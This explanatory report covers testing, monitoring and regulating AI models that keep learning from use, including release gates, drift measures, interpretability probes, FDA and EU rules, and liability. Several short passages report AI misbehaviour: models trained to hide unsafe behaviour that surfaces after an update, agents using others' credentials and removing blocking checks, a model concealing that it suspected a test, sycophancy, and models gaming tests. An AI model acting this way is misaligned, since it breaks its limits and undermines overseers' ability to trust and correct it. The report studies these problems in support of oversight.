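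Both networks now take one training step, of size 0.01, towards turning an input of 1 into an output of 2. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other. The first network's weights both become 1.01, and its output rises to 1.02. The second network's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and its output rises to 2.

Bakman and colleagues then deliberately trained language models to have this kind of hidden fragility. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, but failed them after one step of training on unrelated, harmless data. Larger models could contain more hidden bad behaviour.

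The researchers created the fragility on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models have it. Such fragility is also a bigger problem for an outside tester, who may see only one version, than for the supplier, who can make the update, test the result and discard it if it fails.

### A procedure for each update

Suppose the large platform in the cost example runs refund assistants for thousands of shops. It handles 100 million conversations a year, or about 57,000 every five hours. For each update, its staff and software could do the following:

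1. Log which conversations and reactions go into the update, and which version of the model produced them.
2. Filter out personal data, complaints about justified refusals and suspicious bursts of feedback from single accounts.
3. Save the current checkpoint, then train the new one with methods that protect refusals.
4. Run the new version through the release gate.
5. Release it to a small, randomly chosen share of users.
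6. Watch things that the reward leaves out, such as how many refunds the assistant grants and how often it passes a customer to staff.
7. If something goes wrong, restore the saved checkpoint, along with the notes and instructions that went with it.

The gate needs two sets of test cases, according to *RADE* (2026), a paper on using language models safely. A fixed regression set shows whether the model has kept its old abilities and refusals, and a fresh set reflects how users' requests have changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that suppliers should test the whole system they are about to release, including its memory and tools, and not rely on the scores they used to select the update. For example, if an automatic judge supplied the reward, a high score from the same judge is weak evidence that the update is good. Experienced testers also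 need the power to stop a release. OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though some testers had doubts.

The trial in step 5 can catch common faults quickly. If 5% of the platform's customers get the new version for five hours, they will have about 2,850 conversations with it. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, though someone still has to recognise it. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing. The trial will also miss harm that takes more than five hours to emerge, such as a refund that never arrives.

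A trial also limits the supply of on-policy data, because while 5% of customers try the new version, the other 95% are still reacting to the old one. The platform can either train on far fewer reactions or wait longer between updates to collect more.

### What Cursor and Shopify report

Cursor and Shopify have each described parts of this procedure.

| Step | Cursor's Composer | Shopify's agent |
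|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Test suites, including Cursor's own coding test, to catch significant regressions | An automatic judge scores conversations, but Shopify describes no release gate |
| Safety tests | None mentioned | Safety is one of the judge's four criteria, but Shopify gives no results |
| Trial on some users | An A/B test of Composer 1.5, but no trial described for each update | Past A/B tests, used to check the judge |
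| Monitoring in use | Edit rate and users' reactions | The judge looks for poor conversations |
| Rollback | Not described | Not described |

Jackson et al. and Shopify were writing about training, so their companies may have safety tests and rollback plans that they didn't mention. But customers can't judge protections that a supplier doesn't describe.

OpenAI gives a fuller account of its own testing, though its main models aren't known to learn continuously from use. Besides running fixed tests for known failures, it tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning. It also removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue each one from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. Replaying conversations in this way would suit a supplier that updates its model often, because every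 version is tested on the same realistic cases. However, a model may detect from errors in the simulated responses that it is being tested.

OpenAI looks for rarer failures by giving AI agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. OpenAI then turns such findings into fixed tests, which could run on every update even if the search itself takes too much computing power to repeat every five hours.

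Parts of the procedure remain research problems. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists safety regression testing and automatic drift detection among them. It also recommends testing new documents in a system's external memory for planted instructions and incorrect access permissions, so even a supplier that never changes the weights needs to check new documents before the system uses them.

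### One or two serious faults a year

Even a good gate will let some faults through if it has to check enough updates. One update every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. If 1% of them carry a serious fault, that is 17.5 faulty updates. If the gate misses 10% of those, 1.75 reach users in an average year.

If the faults are independent of one another, the chance of at least one getting through in a year is 83%. To reduce that to 10%, the gate would have to miss only 0.6% of faulty updates. Adding a second check is probably easier. If a trial with a few users catches 90% of the faults that pass the gate, the average number getting through falls to 0.175 a year and the chance of at least one to 16%. The second check helps much less if both checks miss the same faults, such as flattery that scores well in tests and also pleases the trial users.

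A stricter gate also stops more good updates. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good updates, it will raise 87 false alarms a year and catch about 16 real faults. Engineers may begin to ignore the alarms when five in six are false.

The 1% and 10% are assumptions, because neither Cursor nor Shopify has published such rates. The platform could estimate the second figure by deliberately making some versions worse and counting how many pass, much as Shopify does to check its judge.

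### Losing half a point at a time

A gate can also work as designed and still allow a large decline. Suppose it passes any version whose refusal rate on harmful requests is no more than half a percentage point below the previous version's. After 100 updates, or about 21 days at one every five hours, that rate could have fallen from 95% to 45%, although every update passed.

Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They allowed a new version to be up to five points worse on one score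 if it was better on the other.

In one simulation, each proposed version lowered one of two scores by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each step looked like an acceptable trade, but every two steps left both scores 1.25 points lower. A refund assistant could get worse in the same way if its updates alternately weakened its refusals and its willingness to help with harmless requests.

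The rule that compared each version only with the last one approved allowed both scores to decline. Comparing each version with the original instead allowed wide swings when the simulated versions improved and then got worse. For instance, after scores rose from 80 to 95, a later version that scored 80 could still pass. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. In the simulation with swings, however, this stricter rule gave worse average performance than comparing only with the last approved version.

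The platform could therefore compare each update with the previous version, the original and the best earlier score on each measure. It would need to run all of them on the same cases, since users' requests change over time. Even then, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), methods that protect against bio-creep can control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same.

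### Why tests wear out

Half a point is also hard to measure. A standard formula gives the number of test cases needed to estimate a model's accuracy to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ:

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to plan tests of new model versions. Estimating accuracy to within one percentage point, with a one in 10,000 chance of error, takes just over 46,000 cases with known right answers. Estimating it to within half a point takes four times as many, or about 184,000.

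Repeated use makes a test less reliable. If developers learn whether each version passed, they can adjust the next one to suit the test, even without seeing the questions. After 32 versions there are 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures, and the test has to be large enough to give sound results whichever sequence occurs. Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point then takes about 157,000 cases, compared with 63,000 if developers never learn the results. But when a test decides which versions are released, developers can infer the results from the releases.

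Renggli and colleagues' system counts how often developers have used a test set and signals when it has been used too often to be reliable and needs replacing. The old set can then go to the developers as practice material. The researchers considered 32 uses per set reasonable for a team that makes one new version a day, since it would need a new set about once a month. At one version every five hours, a set would last less than a week.

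Their shortcuts reduce the number of cases needed per test to about 2,000 for some common kinds of comparison. People also don't have to judge cases where two versions do the same thing, because those can't affect the difference between them. Such cases are easy to identify when the assistant approves or rejects a refund, but much harder when it writes letters, because the wording differs almost every time.

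Testing a model continuously creates another risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model which learns from all its conversations will also learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. Suppliers should therefore keep test conversations out of the training data. They should also replace some of the hidden tests regularly, while keeping a stable set for comparisons over time.

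### Limits on drift and parts that stay fixed

The same post proposes a limit on how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, with automatic retesting if it goes further. To apply such a limit, a supplier needs a measure of drift. *RADE* offers a simple one:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, refusing or passing the customer to staff. If 12 of 1,000 stored requests get a different type of outcome after an update, *D* is 1.2% and staff can read those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements. *D* misses changes within a type. If the assistant starts promising refunds after 60 days instead of 30, the change does not raise *D* because both replies are answers. The platform would need to test separately whether answers are correct. It should also calculate *D* against a fixed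 version, since small changes between successive versions can add up.

The distance the weights have moved is a poor substitute for measuring how much the model's output has changed. In the network with weights of 10 and 0.1, adding 0.1 to the first weight changes the output by 1%, while adding 0.1 to the second doubles it.

A fixed reference goes out of date when the right behaviour changes. If a shop extends its refund limit to 60 days, a correct new version will differ from the old one in many cases. Someone then has to update the reference deliberately, without relaxing the cases that test refusals.

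Another proposal in the post is to separate the parts of a system that make it safe from the parts that learn. A supplier could freeze the base model and train only small add-on weights, which it can remove at once. But the add-on still affects what the whole model does, so freezing the base doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests. A layer outside the model is more clearly separate. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes one that checks requests before they reach the model and checks its replies afterwards. This layer can learn from failures, but only through seven kinds of update, which are limited in size and filtered for text that would weaken safety. It keeps a copy of every version and a log that staff can add to but not rewrite, so they can restore any earlier version exactly.

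An outside layer is better at catching forbidden content than at catching bad judgement. It can block a reply that contains card numbers, but it probably won't detect that the assistant has started to favour customers who flatter it.

### Watching the model's internal activity

These tests all measure a model's behaviour. A supplier with the weights can also inspect the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading and producing words. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected instead of watching it drive for an hour. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check them after every update and perhaps detect damage before the model's behaviour changed.

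As the post acknowledges, nobody can do this reliably yet because methods for tracking such features through training are immature. Finding the features is also hard. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

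Simpler tools, such as linear probes, are more practical. A linear probe takes the average of a model's activations when it is processing one subject, then measures how closely new activations point in the same direction. In a three-number example from Astral Codex Ten, the average for cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). The probe multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, so a similar pattern such as (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.67, while (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.04. A supplier could build a probe for refusals and run it on every version with little computation. But an update might change which direction represents refusal, so a lower score could mean either that refusals have weakened or that the probe needs adjusting.

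*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic method that turns activations into sentences. It trains two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The better the second copy does, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding. Auditors need this kind of confirmation because nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be faithful.

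Anthropic wants such tools partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misbehaviour as it happens, both in training and in use. His team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, towards safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

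A specialised supplier can use these tools to supplement a release gate, but not to replace it. Cursor could use them on Composer because it has the weights. Anthropic has released trained versions of its text method for popular open models, though a supplier that keeps changing such a model would have to check that the method's descriptions are still accurate. A customer that only rents a closed model can't see its activations.

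### What a small firm can afford

Large suppliers can spread the cost of testing over millions of conversations, but frequent updates still leave little money to test each update. In the cost example, the testing budget was $100,000 a year. Over 1,750 updates, that comes to $57 each, which pays for less than two hours of work at $30 an hour. Nearly all the tests on each update would have to run automatically.

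Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 cases in a day, at two seconds per case. Two seconds may be realistic for a simple picture, but a refund conversation takes about two minutes to label. Labelling the 46,000 cases needed for one precise test would therefore cost the single shop about $46,000.

A test of 200 conversations would cost the shop $200. If the assistant made no serious mistakes in them, the shop could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.5%. At 200 conversations a day, the assistant could still be making up to about three serious mistakes daily. Repeating the test every month would cost $2,400 a year, slightly more than the shop pays for the general model.

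The shop would do better to keep the weights frozen and let software check whatever has a definite answer, such as the refund limit, the amount paid and whether the assistant opened another customer's order. The shop can run these checks whenever someone edits a note or the supplier changes the model. Staff can then spend their time on a few dozen difficult disputes. A layer like *Enmo Safety* is fairly cheap to run because it doesn't call a second model during conversations.

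### Are frequent small updates safer?

Supporters of rapid updates can argue that small changes are easier to trace and reverse than large ones. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it couldn't say for certain which of several combined changes had made the model sycophantic. A supplier that changes one thing every five hours has far fewer possible causes to check. Jackson and colleagues add that short cycles keep the training data on-policy, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

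Good records make this argument stronger. Suppose the platform finds a fault that it knows appeared in the past month, when it released 146 versions. If it kept them all, it can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeat. It will find that version in at most eight tests, and can then check the log to see what went into it. Keeping every version takes a lot of storage, though, because one copy of Composer 2.5 takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a year of copies would need 3.6 petabytes.

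This search works for a fault that appears in one version and stays, but works badly for gradual drift, which has no first faulty version. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits seems to have been closer to drift, since Cursor noticed it as a falling edit rate. Returning to an earlier version is also easy only if someone notices the problem soon, because going back a month discards as much learning as withdrawing one large monthly update.

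Small updates don't necessarily let fewer faults through, either. Suppose the platform combined each month's 146 updates into one release. If each update had a 1% chance of adding a serious fault, 77% of the monthly releases would contain at least one. A gate that missed 10% of faulty releases would then let through about 0.9 a year, roughly half as many as with updates every five hours. The monthly gate could also be much better, because the same budget would provide more than $8,000 per release instead of $57.

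The platform could get some of the benefits of both by releasing small updates every few hours after automatic tests, having people examine one version thoroughly each week, and treating only those examined versions as safe to return to. If it spent $30,000 of its testing budget on the automatic tests, it would have about $1,350 left for each weekly examination, enough for 45 hours of work at $30 an hour. If the examiners found a fault, the platform would lose at most about a week of learning by going back to the last examined version.

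## What does the law require of a system that keeps learning?

Most suppliers can decide for themselves how carefully to test an update. Where the law does require a check, someone usually examines one version of a product, and the maker may then sell it. This works badly for a model that changes every five hours. If each version counts as a new product, an authority would face 1,750 applications a year from one supplier. If no later version counts, the approval soon describes a model that nobody uses any more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that there is no natural boundary between these extremes, since nobody can say whether a model becomes a new version after one million interactions or ten million.

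Medical device regulators were early to face the problem of models that keep learning, and many avoided it by allowing only frozen models. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, the Chinese and Japanese authorities both tend to approve these "locked" versions. The main alternative is to approve a plan of permitted changes in advance.

### Approving the changes in advance

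In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that reads scans. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again.

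Makers need a plan only for changes that would otherwise require a new application, broadly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They only have to document smaller changes. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application, and so does a new purpose for the device. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists other changes that generally don't suit such plans, including fixes for safety problems, new groups of patients and anything that may need new clinical data.

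Suppose a tool marks suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists read those first. It works well until a hospital buys a new type of X-ray machine, whose images look slightly different. The supplier wants to retrain the tool on 4,000 of the hospital's scans. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* names the three parts of a plan, and this supplier might fill them in as follows.

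| Part of the plan | What the supplier might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the weights on adult chest X-rays from new types of machine, to detect the same condition for the same users |
| Modification protocol | Two radiologists label each scan. No patient appears in both the training and test data. On 1,000 locked test scans, the new version may find at most three percentage points fewer collapsed lungs than the authorised one, overall and for each type of machine |
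| Impact assessment | Retraining may help this hospital and harm others, so the supplier tests on scans from all of them and keeps the old version ready |

If 200 of the test scans show a collapsed lung, the new version is allowed to miss up to six more of them than the authorised version did. But if only 20 of those 200 come from the new machine, one extra miss among them raises the miss rate for that machine by five percentage points, and the new version fails. The supplier would need more test scans from that machine before it could use its rule to distinguish a worse model from bad luck.

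The plan would not let the supplier extend the tool to children or to tumours. It also would not cover a hospital that retrained the tool on its own, because the FDA has authorised only the supplier's methods.

### One planned change in about two years

Fibresolve, made by the company IMVARIA, shows how cautious such plans can be. It reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and the FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the scan. If the lung-capacity measurement is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

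They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data they had kept out of training. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, against 34 for the old one, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, against 188. These gains could be due to chance. But the plan required only that the new version be no more than ten percentage points worse, allowing for statistical error, and that it meet the original device's fixed minimum standards. Those standards guard against bio-creep, in which small declines add up over a series of updates.

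Most of the researchers work for IMVARIA, but their account is still good evidence that a supplier can use a plan to improve a product without a new application. It is not evidence about continuous learning, because the researchers made one change that they had specified beforehand, and the device does not train itself on its users' reactions.

Few devices have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology. Even a device with a plan usually does not change between updates. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that most radiology tools cleared by the FDA are locked, so a developer who retrains one must validate and redeploy it. The number of authorised devices that learn in service is unclear, but nothing suggests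 that it is large.

The FDA's guidance allows software to update itself automatically, but these updates are hard to describe. Cursor could state precisely that it adjusts all of Composer's weights every five hours in the direction that users' reactions favour, but a regulator couldn't tell from this what the model would do afterwards. A plan for such a product would have to limit results instead, for example by setting a minimum refusal rate and a maximum distance from the authorised version's behaviour.

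### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but they apply only to uses the Act classes as high-risk. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery, can also be classed as high-risk.

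Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain.

The X-ray tool could easily create such a loop. Suppose 100 patients scanned on the old machine and 100 scanned on the new one have collapsed lungs. The tool flags 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. Radiologists confirm every flagged case but catch only half of the rest, because they read unflagged scans with less suspicion. The hospital therefore records 95 cases from the old machine and 80 from the new one. If the supplier retrains the tool on those records, five collapsed lungs from the old machine and 20 from the new one will be labelled healthy, and the tool will learn to ignore the kind of case it was already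 missing. The supplier could reduce the problem by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's flags.

A hiring tool has a similar problem, since an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It is less clear that Article 15(4) would cover a model that becomes flattering because users reward flattery, since the fault starts in the reward. A lawyer could still argue that flattering replies also shape what users write next.

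### Which changes restart the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications, similar to changes covered by the FDA's plan.

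For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve its plan. An unplanned change also doesn't count as substantial if the system still complies and keeps its purpose. That rule is sensible for one small repair, but a provider that makes hundreds of unplanned changes could judge each of them harmless without anyone examining their combined effect.

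Medical devices in Europe also have their own regulation, which *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* describes as designed for products that stay the same. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, explain that an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and that the cost often leads makers to sell frozen models. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to this regulation. The researchers, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the idea but doubt it will help much with continuous learning, because a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee. They add that American makers have found that the flexibility of their plans depends on what the regulator will accept.

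### When fine-tuning makes a firm a provider

A firm that adapts someone else's model can take on a provider's duties in two ways, depending on what the model is for and how much training the firm does.

Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it sells the system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or gives a high-risk purpose to an AI system that did not have one. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become a provider without changing the model's weights.

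The Act separately regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies such a model becomes a provider if its training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties for the modification then include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

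A refund assistant fine-tuned for less than $100 comes nowhere near a third. Composer 2.5 is far above it, since Cursor's own training made up about 85% of the total. It may even reach the Act's stricter tier. Moonshot trained the base, Kimi K2.5, on about 30 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token:

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

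If that was 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. This estimate is rough, and a provider can contest the presumption, but a specialised model can still fall under these rules.

### When the European rules apply

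The EU AI Act's rules on learning systems don't yet bind suppliers in practice, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. The amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
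| General application of the Act | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Modulos, which sells compliance software, explains that a high-risk system released before the relevant date is exempt from the obligations until its design changes significantly. A system that a public authority uses must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. A hiring tool released in November 2027 might keep learning from recruiters' choices every day. If new weights don't count as a change in design, the tool's behaviour could change entirely while it remained exempt.

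### Would the American bills cover frequent updates?

Several bills on advanced AI are before Congress, but none has become law. They target the largest models and differ in how they treat updates.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the easiest to test against real products. Its July 2026 text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On the estimate above, Composer 2.5 used less than half that. The much larger model that Cursor is training with SpaceXAI, with about ten times the computing, would exceed the threshold. Most small specialised models would be exempt, as their training uses thousands of times less computing than the threshold.

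If someone released an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, however, counting that original training might arguably mean that a small firm that fine-tuned the model for $100 had trained a frontier model too. The heavier duties would still not apply to the firm, because they cover only developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. But every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

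Even when a model is covered, frequent updates to it might not count as substantial modifications. The July text defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new feature, the release of weights and a new option for fine-tuning. An update that changed only the model's behaviour might not qualify, though a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set more detailed criteria. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a gradual rise in flattery would fall far below the threshold.

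Representative Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, the closest any of the three bills comes to regulating change itself. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

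MONITOR's effect on a model that learns from use depends on which versions need approval. If every checkpoint did, nobody could run a five-hour training cycle. If only named releases did, a supplier could get one version approved and then train it on users' reactions for a year without seeking approval again.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, under which the National Security Agency would review powerful models before release and again after substantial modifications. Each review could take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Cursor can produce 144 versions of Composer in 30 days. It could submit new versions while earlier ones were still under review, but users would then be reacting to a model at least a month old, so the data would no longer be on-policy and Cursor would have to return to periodic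 retraining.

### What falls outside all these rules

Many everyday products that learn from use would fall outside every one of these requirements.

| Product | Rules on changes to the model |
|---|---|
| X-ray tool | FDA authorisation in the US, device rules in the EU |
| Hiring tool that learns from recruiters' choices | EU AI Act from December 2027 |
| Composer 2.5 | EU duties for general-purpose models, but below FRONTIER's threshold |
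| Shopify's agent for merchants | Probably none |
| Insurer's agent for burst-pipe claims | Probably none, since the EU's list covers pricing for life and health insurance |
| Companion chatbot built on a small model | Probably none |
| The shop's refund assistant | None |

In the EU, the supplier must design the assistant so that customers are told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Data protection, consumer and contract law also apply, whether or not the assistant keeps learning. But a change in its weights doesn't oblige anyone to check it again.

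This is probably acceptable for refunds, since a wrong refund costs little and the shop or the customer will usually notice it. The companion chatbot is more worrying, because users may like responses that harm them. If 50,000 people use it and 2% are as vulnerable as the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, an update that taught it to encourage them could affect 1,000 people. Its supplier could be far too small for any of the American bills to cover.

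### The burden on small suppliers

The main argument for exempting small suppliers is cost. In the earlier cost example, a supplier serving a thousand shops would come out about $550,000 a year ahead. If an outside review cost $30,000, monthly reviews would take $360,000 of that, and reviews every five hours would cost more than $52 million a year. A single review of a change plan, even at twice the price, would cost $60,000, and automatic tests could then cover the individual updates.

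Legislators have mostly responded with exemptions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the European amendment eased requirements for some categories of business. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that firms which only use other companies' AI tools would have the lightest duties under FRONTIER. By August 2027, EU countries must also have at least one regulatory sandbox running, where suppliers can test products under supervision. Freyer and colleagues think sandboxes could suit adaptive systems, but each one covers only particular projects for a limited time, so it can't replace a general rule.

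Computing and spending are reasonable guides to whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but poor guides to whether an update will mislead lonely users or give a coding agent bad habits. Those risks depend more on who uses the product, what it can do without supervision, and how often it changes. A lighter duty for such products could require suppliers to keep the versions they release, run a fixed set of safety tests, and tell customers how often the model changes. Careful suppliers already do most of this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests stating how long each evaluation remains valid, which would cost almost nothing. It proposes that regulators monitor models in real time, which would cost far more and is easier to justify for a hospital's tools than for a shop's.

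### Who answers for what the model learned?

If the refund assistant learns from grateful customers to promise refunds after 60 days, the shop will usually be liable for that promise. In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The shop could try to recover its loss from the supplier, but software contracts often limit a supplier's liability to about a year's fees, which for this shop is around $2,200.

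Physical injury falls under different rules in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. A maker remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, so the X-ray tool's supplier couldn't defend itself by showing that the original version was safe. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control takes on the maker's liability. This might apply to a hospital that retrained the tool without the supplier's involvement.

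The directive also largely settles the position of ordinary users. A maker is no less liable to an injured person when a third party's actions contributed to the harm. If thousands of radiologists' clicks taught the tool to overlook a collapsed lung, the patient can still claim full compensation from the maker. This seems right, because the maker chose to train on the clicks, while no radiologist could know how one click would change the weights.

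But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business, so it wouldn't help a customer who lost a refund or a company whose software failed because of Composer's code.

Proving the cause may still be hard. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that harm could come from the original training, learning in use or the two together. Saved versions make the cause easier to investigate. If the authorised version flags the patient's X-ray and the version in service does not, an update probably caused the error. Under the directive, a court can order a supplier to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A supplier that kept no old versions could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

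In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. A specialised model can have more than one developer, which leaves open who should pay. Moonshot built the base model for Cursor's Composer, but had no control over what Cursor's users later taught Composer. Unless the fault was already in the base, holding Cursor responsible makes more sense, because Cursor chooses the reward and can stop a release. A customer that supplied bad training data, such as a hospital that mislabelled its scans, could then owe the model's supplier a share of the damages under their contract.
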